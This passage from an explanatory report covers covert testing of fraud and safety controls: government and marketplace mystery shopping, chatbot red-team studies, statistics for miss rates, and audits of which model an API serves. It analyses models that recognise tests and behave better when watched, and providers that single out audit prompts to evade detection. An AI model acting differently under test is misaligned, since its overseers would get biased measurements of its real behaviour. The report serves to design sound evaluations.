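In two of the 2024 cases, the automated check worked but people bypassed it. The investigators applied through insurance brokers, whose software flagged the numbers as unverified. The brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre, and the applications went through with the invalid numbers. In one case, the marketplace also said it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents that nobody had sent. Testing only the software that checks the numbers would have revealed neither problem.

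The 2024 applications used numbers that the government had never issued, so they shouldn't have affected a real person's records. But the government did pay insurers real money, about $2,350 a month for the first four applicants and more than $10,000 a month for the 18. Only the marketplace's operator could have diverted those payments, and telling the operator would have spoiled the test. GAO calls the results preliminary and warns that they can't be generalised to all enrolments. Similar tests for 2014 to 2016 had similar results, however, so the 2024 results are unlikely to be bad luck.

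### Mystery shopping on Temu

In a mystery shopping exercise, testers buy goods as customers would and then examine them. An independent testing organisation did this for the European Commission on Temu, an online marketplace. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests and a high percentage of the baby toys were dangerous. Some chargers caught fire, according to an official cited in *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The testers bought the goods themselves, so the items they tested did not reach families.

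The announcement gives neither the percentages nor the number of products. An exact percentage would show customers how likely they are to buy an unsafe product, but not the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe products that the marketplace fails to stop. Suppose sellers try to list 1,000 unsafe chargers and 100 safe ones, and the marketplace stops 80% of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones. The miss rate is 20%, but the 200 unsafe chargers that remain make up two-thirds of those on sale. The shopper can't calculate the miss rate without knowing how many unsafe chargers the marketplace stopped.

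The fine was for underestimating these risks. Temu said the decision concerned its first assessment, in 2024, and did not reflect its current systems, according to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). But in November 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found faults in the controls themselves, including ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Fakti.bg's *EC* adds that Temu asked for test reports on only a small proportion of goods and often didn't check the documents it received.

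A shopper can't learn any of that from a burnt charger. Unlike campaigners, the Commission can combine its purchases with formal requests for information, as it did before the fine.

### Chatbots and accounts posing as minors

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, has applied the same approach to chatbots. For *Fake Friend* (2025), its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface, and classified 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. The developer interface doesn't apply ChatGPT's protections for accounts with a stated age, so that percentage doesn't measure what a 13-year-old gets from ChatGPT. The conversations in the ChatGPT accounts are better evidence about the product, but there were far fewer of them.

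In March 2026 the group and CNN published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten chatbots in which researchers posed as teenagers planning violent attacks. The researchers used the consumer products. Eight of the ten chatbots usually gave some help. In both tests the replies went only to the researchers, who had no intention of acting on them.

Outsiders who test through the product itself always struggle to get a large enough sample. On Marlow, a campaign group with five accounts could send about 27 fraudulent requests before losing all the accounts. It could make those requests more useful by recording the exact time of each one and giving the list to Marlow's operator after publishing the results. Marlow's engineers could then search the logs to find out which control had acted. The group would have to keep the list private until publication.

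### Who knows about the test

When the operator commissions the test, somebody inside has to know. Otherwise nobody could stop it if an email escaped or if real customers' alerts began to pile up behind invented ones. For Marlow, a small informed group might look like this:

| Person | What they know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Everything | Writes and sends the requests |
| Test controller, a senior manager outside the fraud team | The dates and the accounts | Watches the test and can stop it at any hour |
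| One engineer | The accounts, but not the requests | Maintains the sinks |
| Company lawyer | The kinds of request | Arranges permission |
| Head of fraud review, reviewers and on-call engineers | That unannounced tests happen, but not when | Their usual work |

The head of fraud review is outside the group because, according to witnesses at Y-12, managers passed information down. The controller needs a deputy, since a test that only one person can stop is dangerous when that person can't be reached. Each member should have written instructions not to forward anything, an instruction the 2012 email lacked. If the operator also records when it told each person about the test, it will have a starting point for investigating a leak.

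Before the test begins, the group should agree on the conditions for stopping it. Marlow's controller might stop the test if any message leaves the sinks, if a real alert has waited more than a day, or if staff have started restricting real customers because of the invented cases.

Reviewers may reasonably want a number they can call to check whether an alert is real. If the controller always answered, they could call about every suspicious case and learn which ones were tests. Marlow can instead require the controller's approval before anyone contacts the police or a customer's bank about any case, real or invented. The controller approves the real ones and quietly intercepts the others, so the test still includes the reviewer's decision.

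### Permission

An operator's consent to a test doesn't cover the companies its service depends on. If Marlow rents its model from another company, that provider may notice a stream of requests for fake bank notices and suspend Marlow, which would cut off all of Marlow's customers. The lawyer should get the provider's agreement first, ideally from someone there who doesn't review alerts. The agreement must not exempt Marlow's requests from the provider's own filters, since that would create a special evaluation mode.

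Outside testers usually have no agreement with the operator. Their requests may violate the terms of service, and the operator can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2022, YouTube suspended the channel that campaigners used for a test. Global Witness reports that TikTok suspended their accounts that year in another test, which used ads containing death threats against election workers. Such a suspension is evidence that a control works, but it also ends the test.

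Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The companies would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension.

The legal promise doesn't affect how the service handles a request, so it doesn't make the results less accurate. Protecting the researchers' accounts without affecting the results is harder. If Marlow identified researchers in advance and never suspended them, they could not test suspension, and other systems that used the list might also treat them differently. Marlow could instead suspend them like anyone else and restore their access afterwards through an independent appeal. The researchers would lose some time, but their results would still reflect how the service treats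 ordinary users.

No company can give permission to break the criminal law. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because making or possessing them is generally a crime whatever the purpose. A researcher who tests an image model's refusals by asking for one risks creating an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such material.

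Testers without authorisation have to use a substitute for real illegal images. Many services compare uploaded pictures with a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Marlow's operator could add the fingerprint of a harmless picture to its list, upload that picture from the test tenant, and see whether the account gets suspended. Like the EICAR file, this checks that the mechanism is connected, but not that it would recognise a new illegal image. The plan needs to name who will stop the test and make any report the law requires if real illegal material appears.

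### Whether it is right to deceive staff

The case for secrecy is that customers rely on reviewers' everyday performance, which an announced test can't measure. Even a partial leak may ruin a result, as it did at Y-12. The operator also has a duty to the people a missed fraud would harm, who never agreed to rely on a control that nobody had tested properly.

The first objection to these tests is that reviewers would spend hours on invented crimes without having agreed to it. Some of the material they review is distressing, and seeing more of it for a test is a real burden. They may also conclude that management is trying to catch them out. After the Irish ads, TikTok retrained the moderator who approved them. That may have been sensible, but reviewers who expect tests to single people out have good reason to warn each other. Pay creates a similar incentive, as at Y-12, where the contractor's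 fee depended on its performance.

Reviewers may also dismiss a customer's real alert as a test. This risk is greater when the invented cases are common or easy to recognise. With ten invented cases among 500 real ones, a reviewer who guesses that a case is a test will nearly always be wrong. If the invented cases all involve joinery firms, a reviewer who guesses this only about joinery firms will be right much more often.

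Much of the disagreement goes away if the operator keeps only the timing and the cases secret. Marlow can tell its staff, when they join, that unannounced tests happen several times a year, that they must treat every alert as real, and that nobody will face discipline over a test result. This notice may make reviewers more careful, but it should do so all year, for real and invented alerts alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Once the test ends, the controller can tell the reviewers which cases were invented, so that nobody spends another day investigating them.

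## Calculating what a test result shows

The evaluator sent Marlow 200 fraudulent requests and 16 got through, a miss rate of 8%. A second batch would probably give a slightly different rate, because the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13% for the true rate. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many requests.

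The interval covers only chance variation. If Marlow's model recognises the test, the whole interval can be in the wrong place.

### When nothing gets through

Suppose Marlow stops every one of n fraudulent requests. The true miss rate m could still be above zero. If the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any m that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest rate that remains is

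$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the true miss rate could therefore still be about 1%. For very small tests the approximation is a little too high. A clean day of Marlow's ten-request daily test leaves a rate of up to 26%, not 30%. Thirty clean days bring the bound down to about 1%, provided the service didn't change during the month.

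Very low bounds require many requests and accounts. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean requests, which would use up 600 accounts because Marlow suspends an account at its fifth alert.

Near-identical prompts count for fewer than n. Suppose the 300 requests consist of 30 fraud scenarios in ten wordings each. If Marlow always treats the ten wordings alike, the evaluator has run only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Usually the truth is somewhere in between. With k wordings per scenario and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, a common rule of thumb for the effective number of tests is

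$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 requests are worth about 107, and the bound is about 2.8%.

Kaplan (2026) measured this effect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He asked two small open models questions such as whether they would accept more resources than a task needs, with six paraphrases of each question. Correlation between paraphrases increased the variance of his comparisons by a factor of up to three, so he counted questions, not paraphrases, as the independent units. With a limited budget, Marlow's evaluator should likewise add new scenarios before adding new wordings of old ones.

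The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the test. Three hundred blocked phishing emails say nothing about forged invoices.

### The bias from recognition

The earlier formula for special handling assumed that ordinary requests never receive it. Recognition is less tidy, because a model sometimes takes a customer's request for a test. Let d be the probability that the model recognises a test request as a test, and d₀ the probability that it takes an ordinary request for one. Let a be the miss rate when the model thinks it is being tested and u the miss rate when it doesn't. Then

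$$\text{test result} = d\,a + (1-d)\,u$$

$$\text{rate in deployment} = d_0\,a + (1-d_0)\,u$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives the bias:

$$(d-d_0)(a-u)$$

The table works this out for four cases.

| Case | d | d₀ | a | u | Test result | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2% | 10% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| More realistic test | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2% | 10% | 7.6% | 9.6% |
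| Test that looks like ordinary use | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% | 10% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Obvious test, model does worse when it recognises it | 0.99 | 0.05 | 10% | 2% | 9.9% | 2.4% |

The recognition rates in the first row are close to those OpenAI's researchers found when a model labelled traditional tests and real conversations. With 200 requests, the evaluator would probably see about four misses and calculate a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 5%, which excludes the true miss rate of 9.6%.

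In the last row, the bias has the opposite sign because a is larger than u. This could happen if Marlow's model misjudges what a test is for, as the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study often did. The third row shows that recognition does no harm when it is equally common in tests and in ordinary use.

An evaluator can estimate the miss rate in deployment by running two versions of a test, one easier for the model to recognise than the other. Suppose the model recognises 30% of requests as tests when the account has a convincing mailbox, and the miss rate is 7.6%. When the account is full of names like "Test Supplier 1", the model recognises 99%, and the miss rate is 2.1%. Each additional percentage point of recognition then lowers the miss rate by 0.08 points. If the model takes 5% of ordinary requests for tests, recognition is 25 points lower in deployment than with the convincing mailbox.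 That adds 2 points to the 7.6% miss rate, so the estimate for deployment is 9.6%.

This extrapolation magnifies chance errors. With 200 requests in each version, the 95% interval extends about 5 points on either side of 9.6%. The evaluator also needs good estimates of d and d₀, and both may be too high if a model labels the transcripts.

The formula assumes that recognition is the only difference between the test and ordinary use. Suppose the evaluator's requests are also easier to catch than a fraudster's, so that Marlow misses 6% of the unrecognised ones instead of 10%. With d at 0.30, the test result is 4.8%, which is 4.8 points too low. Recognition accounts for 2 of those points and the easier requests for the other 2.8. Engineering differences can also remain even when recognition is no longer a problem. A model rated OpenAI's simulated deployments as no more test-like than real conversations,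 yet one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

The formula also assumes that recognition causes the difference between a and u. If blatant requests are simply easier both to recognise and to refuse, the formula will predict a bias that doesn't exist.

### Comparing the test tenant with an ordinary account

A parity test looks for special handling directly. With the test tenant as one arm and an ordinary account as the other, the evaluator would run it as follows:

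1. Fix the margin. Before sending anything, the evaluator writes down how large a difference would matter, for example five percentage points in the block rate.
2. Match the requests. Each pair asks for the same fraud in two wordings, and a coin toss decides which wording goes to which arm of the test. Sending identical text twice could go wrong, because a blocklist might catch the second copy.
3. Match the accounts in age, trade and activity, since Marlow treats new accounts differently from old ones.
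4. Send the requests from both arms in random order over the same hours. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so testing one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday could produce a difference without any special handling.
5. Grade the outcomes without knowing which arm they came from.

The ordinary account must not be on any list of test accounts, so it has no sinks. The evaluator therefore has to own every mailbox the account writes to, and the operator has to remove the account's requests from the training data afterwards.

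A useful first step is to compare two ordinary accounts with each other. The true difference is zero, so the result shows how much the measurement varies by chance. Kaplan did this kind of check by sampling every model twice. On his main set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as often as expected by chance. If two of Marlow's ordinary accounts differ by much more than chance allows, something other than the test tenant is affecting the result.

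The number of requests depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. For block rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing a 95% block rate from a 90% one takes about 435 independent requests per arm. On Marlow, that means about 80 accounts per arm.

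Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the arms are equal. With only 200 requests per arm, the same test would detect a real drop from 95% to 90% slightly less than half the time. An operator who wanted a reassuring result could get one by running a small test.

To support a claim of equal treatment, the evaluator has to show that any remaining difference is smaller than the margin. The evaluator usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because each side is tested separately at 5%. Suppose both arms block exactly 92% of requests. With 100 requests per arm, the interval extends 6.3 points either way, so the evaluator can't rule out a five-point difference. With 435 per arm, it extends 3 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a difference that large. Smaller margins require many more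 requests. If the true block rates are both 92%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 505 requests per arm with a five-point margin and about 3,150 with a two-point margin.

Equal results in one configuration don't guarantee equal results in another. Kaplan trained copies of a model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and measured how often each copy declined to seek extra power or resources. When the model reasoned before answering, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice scored within 3 points of the copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 points less often. If Marlow shortens the model's reasoning at busy times, a parity test run on a quiet afternoon doesn't cover those times.

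A parity test also can't detect a problem that affects both arms. If the requests read like exam questions, the model may recognise 99% of them as tests, whichever account they come from. Both arms will then have a miss rate of about 2.1%, and the difference will be zero, while real fraudsters get 9.6% of their requests through. The parity test would correctly show that Marlow doesn't favour the test tenant, but the evaluator would still need realistic requests, or a comparison with real cases, to find the bias that this recognition causes.

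### Auditing which model an API serves

Counting blocked requests reduces each reply to one of two outcomes, blocked or not blocked. Researchers have developed more sensitive tests for customers who buy access to a model through a programming interface (API). These customers see only text, and a provider could save money by giving them a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical test. It asks whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, the pattern of how likely each possible reply is. Their procedure has four steps:

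1. Choose about 25 prompts. In the main experiments, these asked the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the API and ten from a trusted reference, such as the published model running on the auditor's own computer.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same word fragment or character.
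4. Calculate a distance between the two sets, and check whether it is larger than chance would produce between two sets from one source.

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref,API}}$$

where each k̄ is the average number of matching positions. If two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the source makes no difference, it is zero.

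In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that a provider had compressed to reduce computation or altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in the text. The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers audited, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

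A difference in wording isn't necessarily a loss of quality or safety. The distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks. Later studies also suggest that honest providers often differ. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) audited 15 pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model and flagged 14 of them. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the low-level code that runs the model.

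*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore calibrates its test against many legitimate settings instead of a single reference. This makes dishonesty harder to detect. With 200 requests and the same calibration, Gao and colleagues' test never detected a provider that substituted another model for 10% of replies. The company adapted that test itself, so this result calls for some caution, but a separate check closer to the original sampling method gave the same result. The company's own method measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for settings that shift all the replies together, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. It had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 cases. It had no chance, even with 400 requests, in one case where the substitute was an older release of the same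 model served by the model's own developer.

Marlow's evaluator has an easier problem than these auditors because the test tenant and the ordinary account should have the same settings, so any reliable difference between them needs an explanation. The evaluator can also use harmless prompts, so no account gets suspended. Collecting ten replies from each account to each of 25 ordinary questions could reveal a different model or an extra instruction in the system prompt, but not a different fraud threshold in a classifier. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to the model's choice of tools rather than its wording. That would suit Marlow, where sending an email matters more than how the reply is worded.

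Again, finding no difference between the two accounts' replies is not enough for the evaluator to claim that they come from the same distribution. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) provides versions of the MMD test for showing that two distributions are close.

### Partial substitution and singled-out audits

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against the MMD test. When a compressed version of the model wrote 20% of the replies, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

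The auditor can instead try to estimate the share of substituted replies. Zhang and colleagues ask for random numbers or strings, because models have characteristic biases when they try to be random. Suppose the advertised model gives an atypical reply 2% of the time and the suspected substitute 52%. If an endpoint gives atypical replies 17% of the time, the estimated share from the substitute is

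$$\frac{0.17-0.02}{0.52-0.02} = 0.30$$

In tests on commercial models, the method detected a 30% share with an average power of 85%, but only for pairs of models that differed enough.

Some services seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found evidence that some made deceptive claims. Zhang and colleagues cite a measurement in which an endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

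A provider that singles out audit queries is a more serious problem for an evaluator. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise known benchmark prompts by comparing text, send them to the advertised model and send everyone else's prompts to the cheaper one. It could also become more honest whenever it saw repeated prompts. Cai and colleagues analyse this as a possible attack and don't report catching a provider doing it. But Gao and colleagues' method sends the same 25 prompts about ten times each, which would be easy to notice.

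Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, acknowledge the same weakness in their audit. It asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compares how often each answer appears. Each audit cost less than five cents for the four models they priced, and the method distinguished nearly all of the 240 pairs of models they tried. But if a reseller recognises the five prompts, the share of substituted replies in the audit will differ from the share customers get. In the recognition formula, d is then much larger than d₀.

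Other audits try to make their queries less conspicuous. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural questions and sends each prompt only once. However, the auditor must run the advertised model locally to obtain many comparison replies, typically 100 per prompt according to *DiFR* (2025). An auditor cannot do this with a closed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) writes new paraphrases of everyday questions at the time of each audit, so the provider has no fixed list to look for. A provider could still try to imitate the advertised model's answers to every possible question, but that would amount to running the model.

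In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor acts as a normal user and sends random queries, assuming that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of them. If the auditor could check every reply with certainty, 29 queries would give a 95% chance of catching such a provider. The same chance of catching one that cheats on 1% would take 299 queries. The calculation is the same as for the zero-miss bound, and it works only if the provider can't tell the auditor from other users.

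Cai and colleagues think the strongest protection comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and model it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the server's text output by less than 3%. The provider has to adopt it, and customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. For Marlow, the environment could confirm which model and classifier are running, but not whether reviewers treat a test account like any other.

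### Testing repeatedly

A model can change while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testers can use Gao and colleagues' test to check for such changes by comparing new replies with earlier ones from the same API.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If Marlow's evaluator runs a test every month and investigates whenever a result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A stricter limit avoids most of these false alarms. With 200 requests and a normal miss rate of 8%, the evaluator expects 16 misses and might investigate only at 28 or more, which would happen by chance in about 0.3% of months.

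The stricter limit can take months to reveal a small change. If a fault raises the miss rate to 20%, the evaluator will almost certainly notice in the first month. If the rate rises only to 12%, the chance of reaching 28 misses in any given month is about one in five, so detection takes four or five months on average. Combining three months of results helps, because a 12% rate would produce about 72 misses in 600 requests, which stands out clearly from the normal 48 or so.

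Even a year's tests may be too few when failures are rare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model.

The evaluator should also keep every reply. If a new grading method replaces the old one, regrading the old replies will show whether Marlow changed or only the grading did.

### A changed control or changed traffic

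Suppose the number of fraud alerts from Marlow's customers falls from 500 a week to 400. Fraudsters may have given up, or Marlow may be missing more of them. The alerts alone don't show which, but regularly testing Marlow with the same kinds of request can help. If Marlow still stops 92% of the test requests, the traffic has probably changed, but if it now stops only 75%, the control has probably become weaker. As before, the requests need new wording in each round.

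A change in the mix of accounts can also look like a change in the control. Earlier, Marlow missed 5% of fraudulent requests from new accounts and 15% from old ones, and new accounts sent 70% of the fraudulent requests, so the overall miss rate was 8%. If fraudsters start sending half their requests from old accounts, the overall rate rises to 10% even though the rate for each kind of account is unchanged. If the mix stays the same but a fault raises the miss rate for new accounts to 8%, the overall rate also rises to about 10%. Reporting the rates for new and old accounts separately makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

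With a classifier, the operator can go further and run old and new versions on old and new requests. Suppose Marlow's engineers have labelled samples of fraud from two successive quarters, including fraud that victims reported after the classifier had missed it, and find these miss rates:

| | Last quarter's fraud | This quarter's fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 20% | 26% |
| New classifier | 15% | 21% |

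The classifier's live miss rate rose only from 20% to 21% because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The new classifier's miss rate is 5 percentage points lower than the old one's on either quarter's fraud, but the fraud became 6 points harder to catch.

This comparison is run outside the live service, so it leaves out time-outs and missing routes. It also doesn't work for human reviewers, who can't forget what they have learned since last quarter. The two changes may not be independent either, since some fraudsters probably rewrote their messages because the old classifier had blocked the earlier versions.
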